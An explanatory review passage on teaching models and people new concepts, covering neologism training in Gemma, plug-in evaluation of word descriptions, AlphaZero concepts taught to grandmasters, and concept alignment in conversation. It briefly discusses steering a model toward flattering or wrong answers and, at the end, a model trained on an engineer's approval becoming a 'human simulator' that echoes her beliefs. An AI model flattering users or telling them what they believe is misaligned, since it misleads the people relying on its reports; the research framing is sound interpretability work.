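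One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for an answer of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The original Gemma never met these limits in the test, but with the new word it often did. Another new word was used to request variety. When Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it usually said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses more varied and greatly improved its chances of guessing correctly.

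A third word was meant to capture what Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question out of five, and training used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When requests put "extremely" before the word, the answers scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". No training request had put "not" before the word, so Gemma could evidently combine the word with ordinary language.

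These experiments show that new words can control a model, but not that people or the model had lacked the concepts. English already has words for length and variety. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried a harder case. They trained a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability, a property people have no everyday word for. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead.

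The same researchers found that Gemma could often describe its new words without being trained on definitions. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering or single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms and had it answer a questionnaire about each word. Another model condensed the questionnaire answers into a description. To check a description, the researchers used it in requests in place of the new word and measured how much Gemma's answers changed, a method they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

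| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can pass this check and still mislead people. In an earlier, informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, since few people would expect a "lack answer" to be short. The description for wrong answers asked for random words, strings of characters and unfinished sentences. It scored 127% because gibberish is certainly wrong, but it poorly describes incorrect answers in general.

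A second check should therefore involve people. They could read a description and then try to pick out which answers in an unlabelled set Gemma gave to requests containing the new word. If they succeed and the description also passes the plug-in test, people and the model probably interpret the description similarly.

Later studies found other limits. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that when they asked a model about a new word, it sometimes made up more words. In *Concept Tokens* (2026), researchers trained new embeddings on definitions instead of example answers. An embedding for an invented tower in Montevideo gave the model the general idea of a famous local landmark, but when the researchers tested where the model placed the tower, Buenos Aires competed with Montevideo as its location.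 A new word may therefore work better for picking out a concept the model already has than for teaching it a new one.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues allowed Gemma to read new words but not to write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that let a model produce the word, and uses several forms of question instead of only requests such as "Give me a … answer". This could let a model use a new word in its own reports as well as understand it in people's requests.

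### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because computers have played it better than people for decades. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles.

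When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones. For each concept, they looked for a direction $v$, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that satisfied

$$v^\top z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v^\top z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step }t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are AlphaZero's activations in the preferred continuation and a worse one. The direction then represents something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

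Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, these directions were only candidate concepts. The researchers kept a direction only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero solve new positions of the same kind. This test ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining directions because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

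The grandmasters received puzzles instead of verbal descriptions. They first solved puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
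| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The results for single concepts are very uncertain because there were only about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The overall improvement is more convincing, but it may not come from learning the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players.

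The study had no human control group to settle the question. It did have a control for its computer students, which improved less after training on random AlphaZero positions than after training on examples of a concept. The equivalent test for people would be to teach some grandmasters one concept and test them on another.

It is also unclear how AlphaZero's concepts differ from human ones. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoking an enemy pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which let White give up its queen later for a long-term advantage. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the combination was new, as was the kind of position in which AlphaZero used it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it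 is not obvious what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept. AlphaZero may therefore be grouping positions in a way that cuts across human categories. The grandmasters may also have found the right moves by using a different concept, just as the linguist could use "gavagai" correctly in many situations while misunderstanding it.

Teaching people a model's concepts is likely to be harder outside chess. AlphaZero and the grandmasters see the same board and know the same rules, and a strong program can show whether a move is good. A doctor learning a new category from a medical model might have to wait years to find out whether the category predicts how patients fare. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues expect that other people might need different teaching methods.

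### Agreeing on terms in conversation

Two people who mean different things by a word can often find out by talking. *Concept Alignment* reviews research suggesting that people adapt to each other's language as they talk, and that this helps them resolve misunderstandings while solving problems together. One measure of how strongly two speakers influence each other rose in friendly conversations and fell in arguments. However, this measure does not show whether the speakers categorize things in the same way, since two people can have friendly conversations about furniture without discovering that they disagree about whether it includes bookends.

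People also share a lot of experience before a conversation starts. One person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, sour one, but both have seen, held and eaten apples. Rane and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems will need both words connected to experience and the ability to adapt during a conversation.

The methods described above allow little adaptation. A new word's embedding stays fixed after training, and Gemma could not get clarification on whether a borderline answer counted as flattering. The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves but could not try another move and see how it would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest that future studies let them do this to find out why AlphaZero did not choose the moves they had in mind.

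The pump engineer and her model could work in a similar way. She sorts recordings of pumps into groups, and the model picks out two recordings that she grouped together but it separated. She listens again and either learns to hear the difference or explains that both faults need the same repair. Then they both sort new recordings, and the two conditional entropies show how many splits and merges remain.

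If the model adapts to the engineer by training on her approval, it may learn her beliefs along with her words and become a human simulator. The new recordings should therefore include pumps that sound normal to her but turn out to be broken when she takes them apart. A model that has learned only her vocabulary can still label these pumps faulty, while one that has also learned her beliefs will label them normal.
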